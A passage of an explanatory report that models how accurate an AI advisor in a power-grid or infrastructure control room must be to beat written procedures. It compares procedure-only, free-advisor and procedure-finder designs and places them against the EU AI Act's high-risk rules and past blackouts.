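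The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act lists certain uses of AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk in Annex III, which makes them subject to binding duties. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the change is in force, and the law firm DLA Piper includes critical infrastructure among the uses covered by the new date. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives a separate date, 2 August 2028, for some AI safety components built into certain products.

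The original 2024 text of the EU AI Act limits the infrastructure entry in its high-risk list to safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A program that helps prevent dangerous overloads may therefore be high-risk, while one that only searches maintenance manuals may not be. High-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and the text mentions automation bias in particular. It sets no minimum accuracy for an advisor, so the operator still has to decide how accurate the advisor must be.

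### How accurate an advisor would have to be

The choice of aid depends largely on what the operator would use instead. A simple model compares an AI advisor with written procedures, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any real control room.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Share of cases in which the advisor is right | To be found |
| *s* | Chance of success with correct help | 0.95 |
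| *k* | Chance that the operator catches wrong advice | 5/12 |
| *c* | Coverage, the share of cases with a suitable procedure | 0.9 or 0.4 |
| *u* | Chance of success with no help | 0.5 |

The value of *k* comes from the helicopter experiment, in which five of 12 pilots disregarded a wrong diagnosis from the start.

With an advisor, the operator can succeed in two ways: the advice is right, or it is wrong and the operator catches it. With procedures, the operator either has a suitable one or has to manage without. The advisor does better when

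*a·s* + (1 − *a*)·*k·s* > *c·s* + (1 − *c*)·*u*

If procedures cover 90 percent of cases, operators who use them succeed in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5 percent of cases. To beat that, the advisor has to be correct in about 92 percent of cases. If procedures cover only 40 percent of cases, operators succeed in 68 percent, and an advisor that is correct in 51 percent is enough.

Twelve pilots are too few to fix *k* precisely. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, five out of 12 is compatible with anything from about 0.15 to 0.72. The table shows the accuracy the advisor needs across that range, and also when operators never catch a mistake:

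| Coverage | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.15 | *k* = 5/12 | *k* = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 94% | 92% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 86% | 83% | 76% | 49% |
| 0.4 | 72% | 67% | 51% | Any |

The advisor has to be very accurate where procedures cover nearly everything, whatever the value of *k*. Where procedures cover little, the result depends mostly on *k*, which measures how well operators catch mistakes. Given the Halden test with false gauges, a control room should not assume that *k* is high.

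The bottom right cell cannot be correct, since an advisor that is always wrong is not better than a set of procedures. The error comes from assuming that an operator who rejects wrong advice then does as well as one who received correct advice. That was reasonable for the helicopter pilots, who had practised the right response, but in an unfamiliar cascade, an operator who rejects the advice still has to work out what to do. If the model gives that operator only the success rate of the written procedures, the accuracy needed at 40 percent coverage rises from 51 to about 60 percent, while at 90 percent coverage it stays at 92 percent.

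The model also overestimates the benefit of procedures, because it assumes that operators open the right one whenever it exists, and FirstEnergy's operators did not. If operators found the right procedure in only 80 percent of the cases that had one, effective coverage would fall from 90 to 72 percent, and the accuracy the advisor needs would fall from 92 to 77 percent.

The advisor's accuracy and the procedures' coverage are also related, because the cases without a procedure are mostly rare and complicated ones, on which developers have the least data. At a plant with poor coverage, an advisor can be less accurate and still be worth using, but even that level of accuracy will probably be harder to reach.

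Time pressure can make the comparison irrelevant. In the last minute before the Iberian collapse, *s* was close to zero for any aid that needed a human to act. With more time, an advisor could raise *s* by finding an answer sooner, or lower it if operators spend too long checking its advice.

A bad sensor that feeds both the advisor and the operator's displays can lower *a* and *k* together. False readings also undermine written procedures, so the effect on the comparison depends on whether the procedure requires the operator to check a second source.

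If operators lose skill by relying on the advisor, it can seem more worthwhile because it has made them worse. Suppose their unaided success rate falls from 50 to 30 percent. Under the original model, at 40 percent coverage, the advisor would then need to be right only 30 percent of the time, down from 51 percent. To avoid this, a company would have to compare the advisor with operators who still practise without it.

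### Three designs compared

Besides written procedures and an AI that composes its own advice, a company could use an AI that only selects among approved procedures and tells the operator when none fits. The comparison below uses the same values of *s*, *u* and *k*, with these further assumptions:

- **Procedure only:** operators open the right procedure in 80 percent of the cases that have one, and otherwise manage without help.
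- **Free advisor:** the AI composes its own advice, and is right in 80 percent of cases with a procedure and 50 percent of those without.
- **Procedure finder:** the AI picks the right procedure in 90 percent of the cases that have one. When there is none, it reports the gap 90 percent of the time and otherwise offers an unsuitable procedure.

Operators who catch a mistake by either AI do as well as they would have done with procedures only.

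| Design | Success, 90% coverage | Success, 40% coverage | Acts on wrong advice, 90% coverage | Acts on wrong advice, 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | 82% | 64% | Not counted | Not counted |
| Free advisor | 81% | 68% | 13% | 22% |
| Procedure finder | 85% | 64% | 6% | 6% |

The finder works best where the procedures cover failures well, because the operator's main problem there is getting to the right page. It is no better than the procedures alone where coverage is poor, since correctly reporting that no procedure fits doesn't tell the operator what to do.

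The free advisor does best where coverage is poor, but its lead of four percentage points depends on being right in half of the cases that no procedure covers. If it is right in only 40 percent of them, the lead disappears, and at 60 percent the lead doubles. Operators would also act on its wrong advice in more than a fifth of all cases. The company might accept that if the error were starting a spare pump unnecessarily, but four extra successes in 100 would not justify errors such as disconnecting a power station during a shortage.

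A company could also combine the two by letting the AI compose advice only after it has reported that no procedure fits. On the same assumptions, operators would succeed in 86 percent of cases with good coverage and 68 percent with poor coverage, matching or slightly exceeding the best single design in each. With poor coverage, however, operators would still act on wrong advice about as often as with the free advisor, because the combination would not make the improvised advice any safer.

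Much depends on whether the AI can detect that no procedure in its library fits the failure. Engineers could test this by removing a procedure, simulating the failure it was written for, and checking whether the AI reports a gap or offers the next closest match. Passing would not prove that the AI can detect a failure nobody has thought of, and run-time monitors have the same limitation.

In Ohio, a procedure finder that continuously monitored line data could have shown operators the overload instructions they did not know they needed. One that waited for an alarm or a question would have shown them nothing all afternoon. In Spain, a finder would have brought up the oscillation protocol, which the operators were already following. Warning them about the protocol's effect on voltage would have required a simulation or an advisor that could reason beyond the written procedure.

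A company can estimate most of the model's inputs for its own control room. Incident records would show how often a suitable procedure existed and whether anyone used it. Simulator sessions could measure how often operators catch wrong advice, provided that some of the advice is wrong and operators aren't told which. Such tests will be harder for grids. EPRI warns that existing training simulators cannot reproduce the complex behaviour of networks with many solar and wind plants, where operators' experience is least reliable.
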